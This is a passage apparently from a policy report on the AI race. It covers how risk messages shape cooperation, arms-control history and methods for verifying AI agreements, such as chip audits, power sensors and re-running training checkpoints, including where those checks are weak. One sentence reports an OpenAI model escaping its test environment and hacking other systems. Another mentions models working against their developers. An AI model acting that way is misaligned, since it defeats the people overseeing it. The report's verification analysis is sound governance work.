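The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same sessions. In the 145–155 groups that didn't buy complete safety, the chance of avoiding disaster was still at least 30%.

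Nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before its developers lose control of it, or how much safety work would be enough. The experiments suggest that not knowing such thresholds harms cooperation more than not knowing how bad the catastrophe would be. They also suggest that developers' promises to be careful are weak evidence for q while the thresholds are unknown, since most students broke their pledges when the range of possible thresholds was wide.

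These results don't show that AI developers are bound to fail. The students played once for small sums, and nobody could win a prize by being first. The lack of a prize made cooperation easier than in a real race, but the small loss made it harder, because people can cooperate under more uncertainty when the loss is larger. If disaster had cost €150 instead of €15, a chip in the 100–200 game would have returned €1.55 to its buyer, and buying would have made sense. People who think an AI catastrophe would be hundreds of times worse than any benefit of winning might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses of that size.

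### Fear with and without something to do

The most widely used theory of how people respond to frightening health messages, the extended parallel process model, holds that they judge both the threat (how severe it is and how likely to affect them) and whether they can do anything about it. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* explains that a frightening message can lead to danger control, in which people take the protective action, or to fear control, in which they resist the message to make the fear go away. Someone who is frightened and sees no way to avoid the threat may respond with fear control.

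The evidence for fear appeals is better than this theory might suggest. Dolores Albarracín and her colleagues combined 127 research articles, covering 248 samples and over 27,000 people, and found a modest average effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior of about 0.29 standard deviations. In the University of Illinois's *There is something to fear* (2015), Albarracín says the team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. The messages worked better when they included a statement that people could do something effective, but they also worked without one. A smaller meta-analysis from 2013, covering six studies, was less favorable. The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* reports that threat had an effect only when people felt able to act, and feeling able to act had an effect only when the threat was high.

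Researchers still disagree, and most of the evidence is about what people think rather than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found bigger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and it found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

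Fatalism is also more likely in a race than in a vaccination campaign, because a tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it even if the neighbors refuse, while a developer's restraint may protect nobody if a rival carries on. So telling a developer "you can do something about this" has to include a claim about rivals. A developer who doubts that claim is more likely to become fatalistic, like a frightened patient who has no vaccine.

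### Experiments on AI-risk messages

Messages about catastrophic AI risk change people's beliefs about it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. There was no consistent evidence that this made people worry less about immediate harms such as bias and job losses. But someone who comes to see AI as more dangerous could want either a pause or a faster national program.

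A master's dissertation at the University of Oxford comes closer to measuring what people want done. Its author, who posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce it, a mixture, or nothing. The frightening article raised perceived risk most, with 9% of its readers calling the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development most. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not significant. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's result partly to its readers' stronger belief that regulation would work, as the fear-control theory would predict. She warns that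 she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter added that, with only one article per tone, something other than tone might explain the differences.

Live discussion may move people further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered it and none raised it. The audience chose to attend and the study reports no comparison group, so the results are weak evidence about people who would not attend such a talk.

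Getting people to act is harder. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would most and least make them want to do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall. The researchers suggest that people defend themselves against reminders of death, which would be a form of fear control. But respondents had to choose between messages, so a message can come last and still have some effect. Shorter deadlines don't necessarily help either. In a 2024 experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Anil Menon and a colleague told people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and those given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed.

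Few researchers have tested whether risk messages increase support for racing. In an early survey experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans read an argument for staying ahead of China, a warning that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, or an appeal to common humanity. Only the warning had a clear effect, a 27% reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The warning was about the race itself, so it couldn't easily be used to argue for racing faster.

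A warning about AI in general may work differently. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers measured beliefs without trying to change them, so something else, such as a general sense that the world is dangerous, might explain both attitudes.

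American voters say they prefer caution when pollsters spell out the trade-off. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority would accept stricter rules even if China took the lead. Answers are more mixed when the question is only about leadership. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of Americans consider it extremely or very important that their country lead the world in AI, while 22% consider it not too important or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* found that support for American leadership rises with familiarity with AI. If the same holds for the officials and engineers who make the decisions, they may lean further toward racing than voters do.

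### The ozone layer and the Trojan horse

Scientific warnings have sometimes led to restraint. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals.

The warnings gave governments a reason to act, but Barrett and Dannenberg credit the treaty's trade restrictions with making it work. A country that loses more by being shut out of trade than it gains by continuing to pollute will want to join as long as it expects others to. Similarly, in the two-developer game, if a developer that raced alone lost 3 in sanctions, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium whenever p was above 0.05, not 0.2. The treaty's restrictions thus made up for limited fear of the danger, and such sanctions are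 useful when estimates of p are low or disputed.

AI is a harder case than chlorofluorocarbons, because manufacturers could replace those chemicals and nobody expected to dominate the world by making them first. Belief in that kind of prize turns an estimate of danger into a reason to hurry. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. They therefore concluded that the United States had to stop China from building it first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes fear of falling behind as a powerful political argument against regulating AI.

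Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, thinks this argument rests on a confusion between what people are doing and what is good for them. Even if everyone is rushing to build AI, that doesn't show that rushing serves their own interests. She compares the developers to cities that are each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies get one, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city that sees its neighbors hauling horses learns only that they think it is a good idea. Grace objects to calling this an arms race because people use the label to justify imposing huge risks on others, and because they give up on coordination when they assume their rivals won't change course.

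In terms of the game, Grace warns against inferring q from behavior, because a reluctant racer looks the same as a committed one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race, which is some reason to think attitudes haven't hardened.

The comparison is weaker if an uncontrolled AI would kill everyone wherever it was built. Soldiers hidden in a neighbor's horse would sack the neighbor's city first. With such an AI, choosing not to build one wouldn't save you if someone else did, and fatalism or racing would make sense again. Grace's argument is strongest for dangers that fall mainly on whoever builds the system, or that grow with each additional builder.

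Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify dangers of this kind for a country racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all mental tasks. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished. Losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it, and even an obedient system would give its owners enough power to overwhelm democratic checks at home. They conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they believed others would. But they assume that states are rational and well informed. A leader who is sure of keeping control would accept their premises about power and reject their conclusion.

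### When the honest figure is low

Forecasters have a duty to be accurate, and an accurate figure may be reassuring. In the two-developer game, mutual restraint makes sense only if the loss from catastrophe exceeds 4/p. If a developer sets p to the 2022 tournament's median estimates for extinction from AI, the loss would have to exceed 133 at the experts' 3% and 1,000 at the superforecasters' 0.4%, compared with a prize of 10 for racing alone. A leader who puts the loss below that threshold will race.

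Reassurance about one kind of harm can also weaken support for rules. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidizing the technology. A low extinction estimate seems likely to shift opinion in the same direction, though the effect may differ.

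A low figure can also mislead because the forecaster has assumed that people will probably be careful. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance that developers will test their systems thoroughly, which would leave a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that they won't, which would leave a 9.1% risk. The overall estimate is 1%. A developer who hears "1%" and drops its testing raises the risk to 9.1%.

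Suppressing low estimates would be a mistake, because people who publish only alarming numbers soon stop being believed. Going faster may be right if a danger really is small and bearable, but a low probability alone doesn't settle that. *Big bang, low bar* disputes critics who want to set aside AI's existential risks as hypothetical, and its title suggests the reason is that larger possible harms should need less evidence to be taken seriously.

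### How to present a figure

Readers of a range need to know what is uncertain. "Between 3% and 20%" could mean that experts disagree about how dangerous a given system is, or that nobody knows which system would be dangerous. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups had little trouble when they didn't know how large the loss would be, but failed when they didn't know where the danger began. A publisher with money for one more study should therefore spend it on finding that threshold. If scientists can't find it, rivals can agree to stop at a chosen test result, well on the safe side of the likely range. Crossing that limit wouldn't in itself cause a disaster, so the agreement needs penalties.

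A risk estimate should state its condition in the same sentence as the number. In a survey after the Harvard event, the median attendee put the risk from unimpeded AI development at 70%. A headline reading "Audience sees 70% chance of AI disaster" would turn a warning about one policy into a forecast that seems to hold whatever people do, which invites fatalism.

The figure should also come with an action and an estimate of how much the action would help. For example, with invented numbers:

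> If developers keep releasing systems as they do now, the panel puts the risk at 20%. If the five leading developers all waited for an outside safety test, it would be 8%. If only one waited, it would be 19%.

The last number may disappoint a developer hoping to make a difference alone, but it shows that most of the benefit comes from the others agreeing. An estimate that left it out would persuade only people who didn't think to ask about it.

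For the general public, the order of the message may matter too. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a story in favor of safety rules worked with both conservatives and liberals when it began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to catastrophe. These findings come from focus groups run by a consultancy, so publishers can use them to draft messages and then test the drafts. They can show different versions to people from the intended audience and ask how dangerous the race is, whether rivals would hold back, whether the proposed action would work, and what they themselves would do. A version that makes people think the race is more dangerous and rivals are less likely to hold back will probably encourage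 racing.

Other people's beliefs can be as persuasive as the estimate itself. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for beneficial uses of AI. In a race, the beliefs that matter are those of rivals. A neutral organization could ask the heads of ten laboratories, privately and at the same time, whether they would accept a three-month pause if the others did. Publishing the total would raise everyone's q if eight said yes and lower it if only two did. A long silence after the survey would have much the same effect as publishing a low total. Even if eight said yes, the laboratories would still want a way to check that the others had paused, because fewer than one student in five kept a pledge when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips.

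## Decide when verification helps those who want an agreement

Any laboratory can promise to pause. One that means to keep the promise and one that means to break it will sign the same statement, so a signature tells rivals very little. Verification could tell the two apart. The argument that it helps careful actors more than racing ones has four steps:

1. A developer that means to comply gains from being believed, because its rival will then hold back too.
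2. A developer that means to cheat loses from being caught, because its rival will then race.
3. A credible check is one that compliant developers usually pass and cheats usually fail.
4. So a credible check helps conditional cooperators to find each other, and unconditional racers can't easily exploit it.

In the two-developer game at p = 0.25, each developer gets 6 if both hold back and 0 if both race. A compliant developer therefore gains 6 if it can win its rival's trust, and should accept any inspection that lowers its payoff by less than that. An unconditional racer that puts the danger at only 0.1 expects 8 if its rival trusts it and holds back, and 3 if the rival races too, so being caught lowers its expected payoff by 5.

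Agreeing to an inspection is a weak sign of good faith, because a racer may accept and hope not to be caught. If rivals take a refusal as a confession, the racer gets 3 by refusing. If it accepts an inspection that catches 80% of cheats, it gets 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4 on average, so it accepts. Rivals therefore learn something only from the result, unless the agreement adds a penalty for getting caught. In this example, a penalty above 1.25 would make the racer refuse.

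### When silence looks bad

Economists have a stronger version of the argument, in which cheats reveal themselves by saying nothing. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1979) concluded that any information a salesman withholds must be unfavorable to the product. Sanford Grossman reached the same result independently, and both published it in 1981.

Suppose ten laboratories each have a different safety score from 1 to 10. Each can prove its score for free, and outsiders assume that a silent laboratory has the average score of all the silent ones. If all ten are silent, that average is 5.5, so the laboratories at 6 and above prove their scores. The average of the rest is then 3, so those at 4 and 5 prove theirs. Then the laboratory at 3 does, and then the one at 2. Only the laboratory at 1 stays silent, so outsiders can infer its score.

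Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list the assumptions behind this result. Disclosure must cost nothing, and the audience must know that the other side has the information. Developers in a race may not meet either condition.

If a laboratory loses the equivalent of 2 points by proving its score, the laboratories at 6 and above still come forward. The laboratory at 5 would end up with 3, which is no better than the average of the silent group, so it stays silent along with those below it. Outsiders then can't distinguish it from the laboratory at 1. In a race, the main loss usually comes from inspectors seeing other secrets on their way to the evidence. The leading laboratory may have the most valuable secrets, so it might stay silent even if it is very careful.

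The audience may also be unsure what evidence exists. A laboratory that never ran a secret training project may have no records to prove that, and inspectors can't tell whether it is withholding records or has none. According to the Duke University slides, this "benefit of doubt" lets some informed parties withhold bad news without the audience assuming the worst.

Outsiders can badly misread a refusal to be inspected, as they did with Iraq in the 1990s. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) draws on research by Gregory Koblentz to explain why Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived and to the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programs and guarded him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq had suspended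 its programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, without accounting for the danger that proving otherwise might have posed to Saddam's life.

### How much a clean report is worth

At p = 0.25, a developer needs to be at least 83% confident that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. Suppose developer A is 60% confident that its rival B will hold back. A inspects B with a method that catches cheating 80% of the time and wrongly accuses an honest developer 5% of the time. Of 100 rivals like B, 60 would be honest and 40 would cheat. Of these, 57 honest developers and 8 cheats would get clean reports. A clean report therefore raises A's confidence to 57/65, or about 88%, which is enough for A to hold back.

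If the inspection catches only half the cheats, the other 20 get clean reports. A's confidence then rises only to 74%, so A races. The next table shows what share of cheats an inspection must catch for a clean report to persuade A, with false alarms held at 5%.

| A's confidence before the inspection | Detection rate needed at p = 0.25 | Detection rate needed at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 81% |
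| 40% | 87% | 49% |
| 60% | 72% | No inspection needed |
| 80% | 24% | No inspection needed |

A higher risk estimate can thus make up for a weaker inspection, and vice versa. A funder who can't improve one might still improve the other.

False alarms damage trust. After an alarm from the 80% inspection, A's confidence falls to 9%, and A would need three clean reports in a row to bring it back above 83%, even if each inspection were independent of the last. When two honest developers inspect each other, there is about a 10% chance that at least one inspection gives a false alarm. An agreement therefore needs a way to investigate disputed findings before anyone acts on them.

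The inspections also have to be mutual. If A inspects B but B can't inspect A, B stays at 60% and races. A expects this and races too, even if its report on B is clean.

### When the danger looks small

A developer who puts p below 0.2 would still expect to gain more by racing, even with proof that its rival is holding back. At p = 0.1, that proof raises the value of racing from 3 to 8, because the developer could have the prize to itself. Restraint would bring only 6.

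In this game the developer would have raced anyway, and its advantage from racing rather than holding back narrows from 5 to 2 once it knows that its rival is holding back. If the payoff from racing alone were 14 instead of 10, the advantage would grow from 5 to 6. A developer still deciding how much to spend on racing would then have a reason to spend more.

Inspections can still help at low p if they come early enough for the rival to respond. Suppose both developers believe p is 0.1 and agree that if either catches the other cheating, it will race too. A developer that cheats now gets 8 if it escapes detection and 3 if it is caught, while one that complies gets 6. Ignoring false alarms, cheating is worse than complying if the inspection catches more than 40% of cheats. This is lower than the 72% A needed at p = 0.25 because the inspection now has to deter B rather than reassure A about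 a choice B has already made.

Abraham and colleagues make the same point about repeated decisions, where a country can punish a rival for accelerating only if it can detect the acceleration. So when leaders think the danger is small, inspections are worth funding only if the parties have also agreed how to respond to cheating and will have time to do so.

### What inspectors learn by accident

States often refuse inspections because an inspection good enough to prove compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. Coe and Vaynman use this transparency-security trade-off to explain why rivals spend so much on arms when an agreement could leave both better off. They calculate that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other would cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could end that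 fear by letting inspectors in.

In their model, state B can arm in secret, and state A can monitor it or respond with sanctions, war or arms of its own. An agreement has to offer B more than cheating would. If the states barely discount the future, B complies roughly when

λG − k ≤ [λ + τ(1 − λ)]S.

Here k is the cost of one round of secret arming, and λ is the chance that the round succeeds. G is what B gains by becoming newly armed, and S is the two states' combined savings from the agreement. τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded.

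Suppose k is 1, G is 50 and S is 10 (invented numbers). A needs to catch at least 33% of attempts if each round has a 10% chance of success, and at least 88% if the chance is 20%. Anything that helps a cheat finish sooner therefore requires much better monitoring. This is worrying for AI, because research that speeds up development could make an existing inspection system inadequate.

For an agreement to work, B must be open enough for A to detect cheating, but not so open that A would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm B than keep the agreement. Rivals can reach a deal only if some level of openness meets both conditions. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, B could safely be as open as A needed, and a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat.

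Weapons require more intrusive inspections if they are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products. Inspections are riskier for the inspected state if the weapons share a building with other secrets or if the government normally conceals a great deal.

### Agreements that worked and agreements that didn't

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how negotiators can redesign an inspection until both sides accept it. The treaty eliminated the land-based intermediate-range missiles of the United States and the Soviet Union. These missiles were on mobile launchers that satellites couldn't track reliably, so each side needed inspectors.

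In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused. American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet spies.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to only one production facility. They designed a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. Both sides understood that some violations might go undetected. Soviet political leaders also decided that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing but not dangerous to reveal.

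Between the world wars, the great powers failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so spies couldn't tell who was cheating. Inspectors could have told, but British officials feared that inspections would reveal how low Britain's military stocks had fallen, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

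The same powers did agree to limit large warships, and that agreement needed no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and reporters noticed. Satellites later made nuclear missiles in fixed silos visible too. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites explain why the SALT I talks between the superpowers succeeded after a similar attempt in 1964 had failed.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. Abraham and colleagues cite it as a case of adversaries restraining themselves because of a shared danger, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program while a party to it. By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, biological weapons are a very hard case for verification, because the work is small-scale and resembles ordinary medical research. Convincing inspections would have to reach many laboratories that hold legitimate secrets.

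Coe and Vaynman's three settings (Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. So the trade-off arose in some of the most expensive arms races in history, but this doesn't show that it caused the spending. Coe and Vaynman also didn't count how often rivals failed to agree even though inspection was easy.

### Would a superintelligence agreement need perfect checks?

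Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement not to build superintelligence could survive imperfect inspections because a race would be so dangerous for everyone in it. They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a state that is more than 11% confident its rival will also hold back, far below the 83% needed in the two-developer game at p = 0.25. Even a state that started at 5% would reach 20% after a clean report from the inspection that catches 80% of cheats.

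Those payoffs already assume that racing alone is worth much less than mutual restraint. Another of their examples is less hopeful. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers losing control and China building it equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too.

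After a clean report from the 80% inspection, the United States would raise its confidence from 80% to 95% and hold back. After a clean report from the 50% inspection, its confidence would rise only to 88%, and it would still go ahead. If it also counted the risks of war and of a coup at home, and put the total danger of its own project at 30%, it would hold back without any inspection. So the quality of inspection that rivals need depends heavily on how dangerous they think their own projects are.

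Katzke and Futerman also think that the transparency-security trade-off would be mild. They draw on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which studied technologies with both civilian and military uses. Arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell the two uses apart and the technology isn't integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, so Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty covering all of it to fail. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centers that rivals could see from outside, and nobody's economy would depend on a system that didn't exist yet.

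They concede that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites, or need much less computing power. Another difficulty is that a company might reach superintelligence by improving the general-purpose models it already sells, using the same data centers. Inspectors would then have to judge how far an ordinary commercial product had advanced, a problem similar to the one that defeated limits on aircraft in the 1930s.

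### Sharing knowledge in exchange for restraint

Rivals may be able to make an agreement with poor inspections if each would lose something valuable when it broke down. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a pact between a leader and a laggard in a race toward transformative AI. The laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing. Under the pact, the laggard saves the cost of research, the leader is sure of arriving first, and there are fewer accidents because only the leader tries out new technology.

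Cash may not work as well as shared knowledge. A leader that paid its rival to stop would keep pulling ahead until the rival could no longer catch up, and would then have no reason to keep paying. The rival can foresee this and may refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the rival close enough to threaten to rejoin the race.

That threat works only when the laggard is a certain distance behind the leader. When the stakes are high and ordinary AI advances are fairly valuable, a laggard that is too close would rather try to win, and a leader that is too far ahead has no need to share. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact holds if the laggard is two discoveries behind but fails if it is one or three behind.

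The pact still held in some cases when the leader couldn't see whether the laggard was doing secret research, for instance when the transformative system was likely to be a long way off or accidents were very harmful. It could also hold when the laggard couldn't see the leader's discoveries, if the leader shared something on a fixed schedule. These results come from numerical searches over a simplified two-player model, and they show that such pacts are possible without establishing that they are likely.

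One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it as a plain ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. However, some research has found that countries receiving civilian assistance were more likely to pursue the weapons, and some historians doubt that the treaty was meant to trade this assistance for a promise not to build them.

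An AI pact would carry a similar risk, since the leader would be strengthening the rival it wanted to restrain. It would also keep the gap between them fixed and fairly small. If the race resumed and a small lead decided it, Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests that close rivals who can see each other's capabilities would cut safety drastically.

### If rivals wouldn't comply anyway

Some skeptics think inspections address the wrong problem. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, ridicules the idea that hostile opponents will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It adds that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations and keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

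These are separate claims. The first amounts to starting with very low confidence in the rival. At p = 0.25, someone who starts at 20% needs an inspection that catches 95% of cheats, so the skeptic has a reason to demand excellent inspections but not to reject all of them. The superpowers also gave up a whole class of missiles while they were still rivals, which counts against the strongest version of the claim. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, arms control is possible whether relations are tense or good, and people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

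The second claim is more damaging because better sensors can't fix the problem. In the example at p = 0.1, inspections deterred cheating if they caught more than 40% of it and the other side always responded. If the other side responds to only half the violations it detects, inspections must catch more than 80%. If it responds to fewer than 40%, even perfect inspections won't deter cheating. Katzke and Futerman think that fear of the resulting conflict may be enough to enforce a superintelligence agreement, but that depends on leaders being willing to act on an unwelcome report.

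Even governments willing to accept inspections may hesitate to propose them. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* explains that officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow worry that if they seem too eager, the other side may demand concessions elsewhere in return. An offer to accept inspections can therefore look like weakness instead of honesty. A neutral organization could reduce this problem by putting the same proposal to every party at once.

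A signature doesn't show that a state has become careful. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) observes that governments negotiate for disarmament, for stability and for advantage, often all at once. A developer that lags in one kind of research might sign a ban on it, comply fully, and race in everything the ban doesn't cover. Before backing an inspection project, a funder should find out what the agreement doesn't cover, and ask each party to write down what it will do after a confirmed violation and how quickly.

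## Choose ways to check AI agreements without exposing secrets

Two rivals who want an agreement and have settled how they will respond to cheating still need an inspection that both can accept. It has to catch enough cheating to reassure the inspecting side, but reveal little enough else that the inspected side allows it. What to inspect depends on what the agreement limits.

A limit on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is the easiest kind to check from outside. Training a leading model uses thousands of specialized chips for months, and those chips need buildings, power and cooling.

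A limit on types of training is harder to check. Suppose an agreement bans training models to do AI research without human help. Power readings might show that a data center is training a model instead of serving customers, but they wouldn't show what the model is learning. That evidence is in the code and data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

Limits on deployment are easier to check for public releases, which anyone can see, than for models that only a company's own staff use. Some of the worst dangers may arise during internal use, long before a release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo tests whether models work against their developers, so it would gain from more of this testing. Promises about safety practice, such as monitoring every internal use of a model, leave almost no physical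 trace, so the evidence is in company records and employees' memories.

### What an inspector has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, show how to restate many such limits as rules about models, data and code. For example, a developer that ignored an order to stop work on a model would end up with a new model that performed better and had a suspicious training history. One inspection system could therefore serve many agreements. It would have to establish four things about a developer:

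1. It used its chips in the way it declared.
2. The declared uses comply with the agreement.
3. It did nothing else on a large scale in its known data centers.
4. It has no large hidden data centers.

A cheater will target the least reliable check. If the first three would each catch 90% of violations and the search for hidden data centers would catch 30%, the whole system would catch about 30%. A funder should find out which check is weakest before paying to improve any of them.

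Baker and colleagues want several independent methods for each check. Two inspections that each catch half of all cheats would together catch 75% if their failures were unrelated. One such inspection wasn't enough to make a developer hold back at p = 0.25 if it began 60% confident that its rival was complying. Clean reports from both would raise that confidence to 84%, just enough for the developer to hold back. The chance of a false alarm would also rise, from 5% to nearly 10%.

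The methods in their working paper, which has not had formal peer review, cover projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. Smaller projects can escape inspection. Better chips and algorithms also reduce the hardware needed for a given ability each year, so Baker and colleagues see inspection as a way to watch the most advanced systems while people prepare defenses.

### Proving a match without showing the object

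Nuclear inspectors face an extreme version of the secrecy problem. To confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads, they need to examine them, but a warhead's design is one of a state's most closely guarded secrets. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way around this based on zero-knowledge proofs, which are used in cryptography to show that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

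The method compares the warhead with a template, another warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because inspectors picked it at random from a deployed missile. Neutrons pass through each object onto a grid of detectors. The counts would normally form a picture of the inside, so the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with enough counts to bring every total to the same number.

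Suppose that number is 100, and a genuine warhead lets 30 neutrons reach one detector and 80 reach another (invented numbers). The host preloads the first detector with 70 and the second with 20. After the exposure both read about 100, as does the rest of the grid, so the inspector sees a blank picture. A fake that let 50 neutrons reach the first detector would make it read about 120.

A dishonest host could preload the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly assigns one to the template and the other to the warhead under test. A host who had tailored one set to a fake would have a one-in-two chance of the inspector pairing that set with the fake, and would otherwise be caught. The chance of escaping detection in all of ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

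AI inspections can copy the inspector's random choice and the yes-or-no answer from the warhead test. They rarely have a template, though, because inspectors usually need to know whether a model has some property, not whether it matches another model. The warhead test also can't detect warheads hidden elsewhere, and no test of a declared AI model can rule out an undeclared one.

### Checking declarations against chips and power

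The simplest AI inspection is an audit of chip time. Suppose a developer declares that it had 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. It says it used 600,000 to train a permitted model and 270,000 to serve customers. The remaining 30,000, about 3%, need an explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to such gaps in steps, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, or a temporary pause at the data center.

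Declarations can be false, so the inspector also needs physical evidence. Sensors on the power supply could reveal undeclared work if the declared work runs more slowly than it should, the chips draw more power than it requires, or the pattern of power use doesn't fit it. A power reading exposes far less than a copy of the model would. The inspected side may still fear that the sensors contain spying equipment, so Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple public design and that the inspected side take apart randomly chosen sensors.

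The main weakness is imprecision. If the readings are accurate to within 5%, a developer with 10,000 chips could hide the work of 500, and one with 200,000 could hide the work of 10,000, enough for a large project. Reducing the error might require a sensor for every chip, or millions in total. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less exact. Researchers also haven't fully worked out how to draw reliable conclusions from the readings.

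Network taps would record random samples of the data passing between chips. They would reveal much more about what the chips are doing than power readings, so they would put more secrets at risk. They work only if the data is unencrypted or the analyzing device has the key, and the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips.

### Re-running a sample of the work

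A developer could account for every chip-day by declaring a harmless training run that never took place. An inspector can test the declaration by repeating parts of the run:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model but makes it very hard to substitute a different copy later.
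2. After the run, the inspector picks some of the intervals at random.
3. A trusted computer starts from the saved copy, repeats that stretch of training with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next copy.

If the run has 1,000 intervals and the inspector repeats 20, the check uses about 2% as much computing as the original run. If the developer faked 10% of the intervals, the chance of catching at least one is 88%. If it faked 1%, the chance is 18%. Sampling will therefore usually expose a run that is mostly invented but can easily miss a small change.

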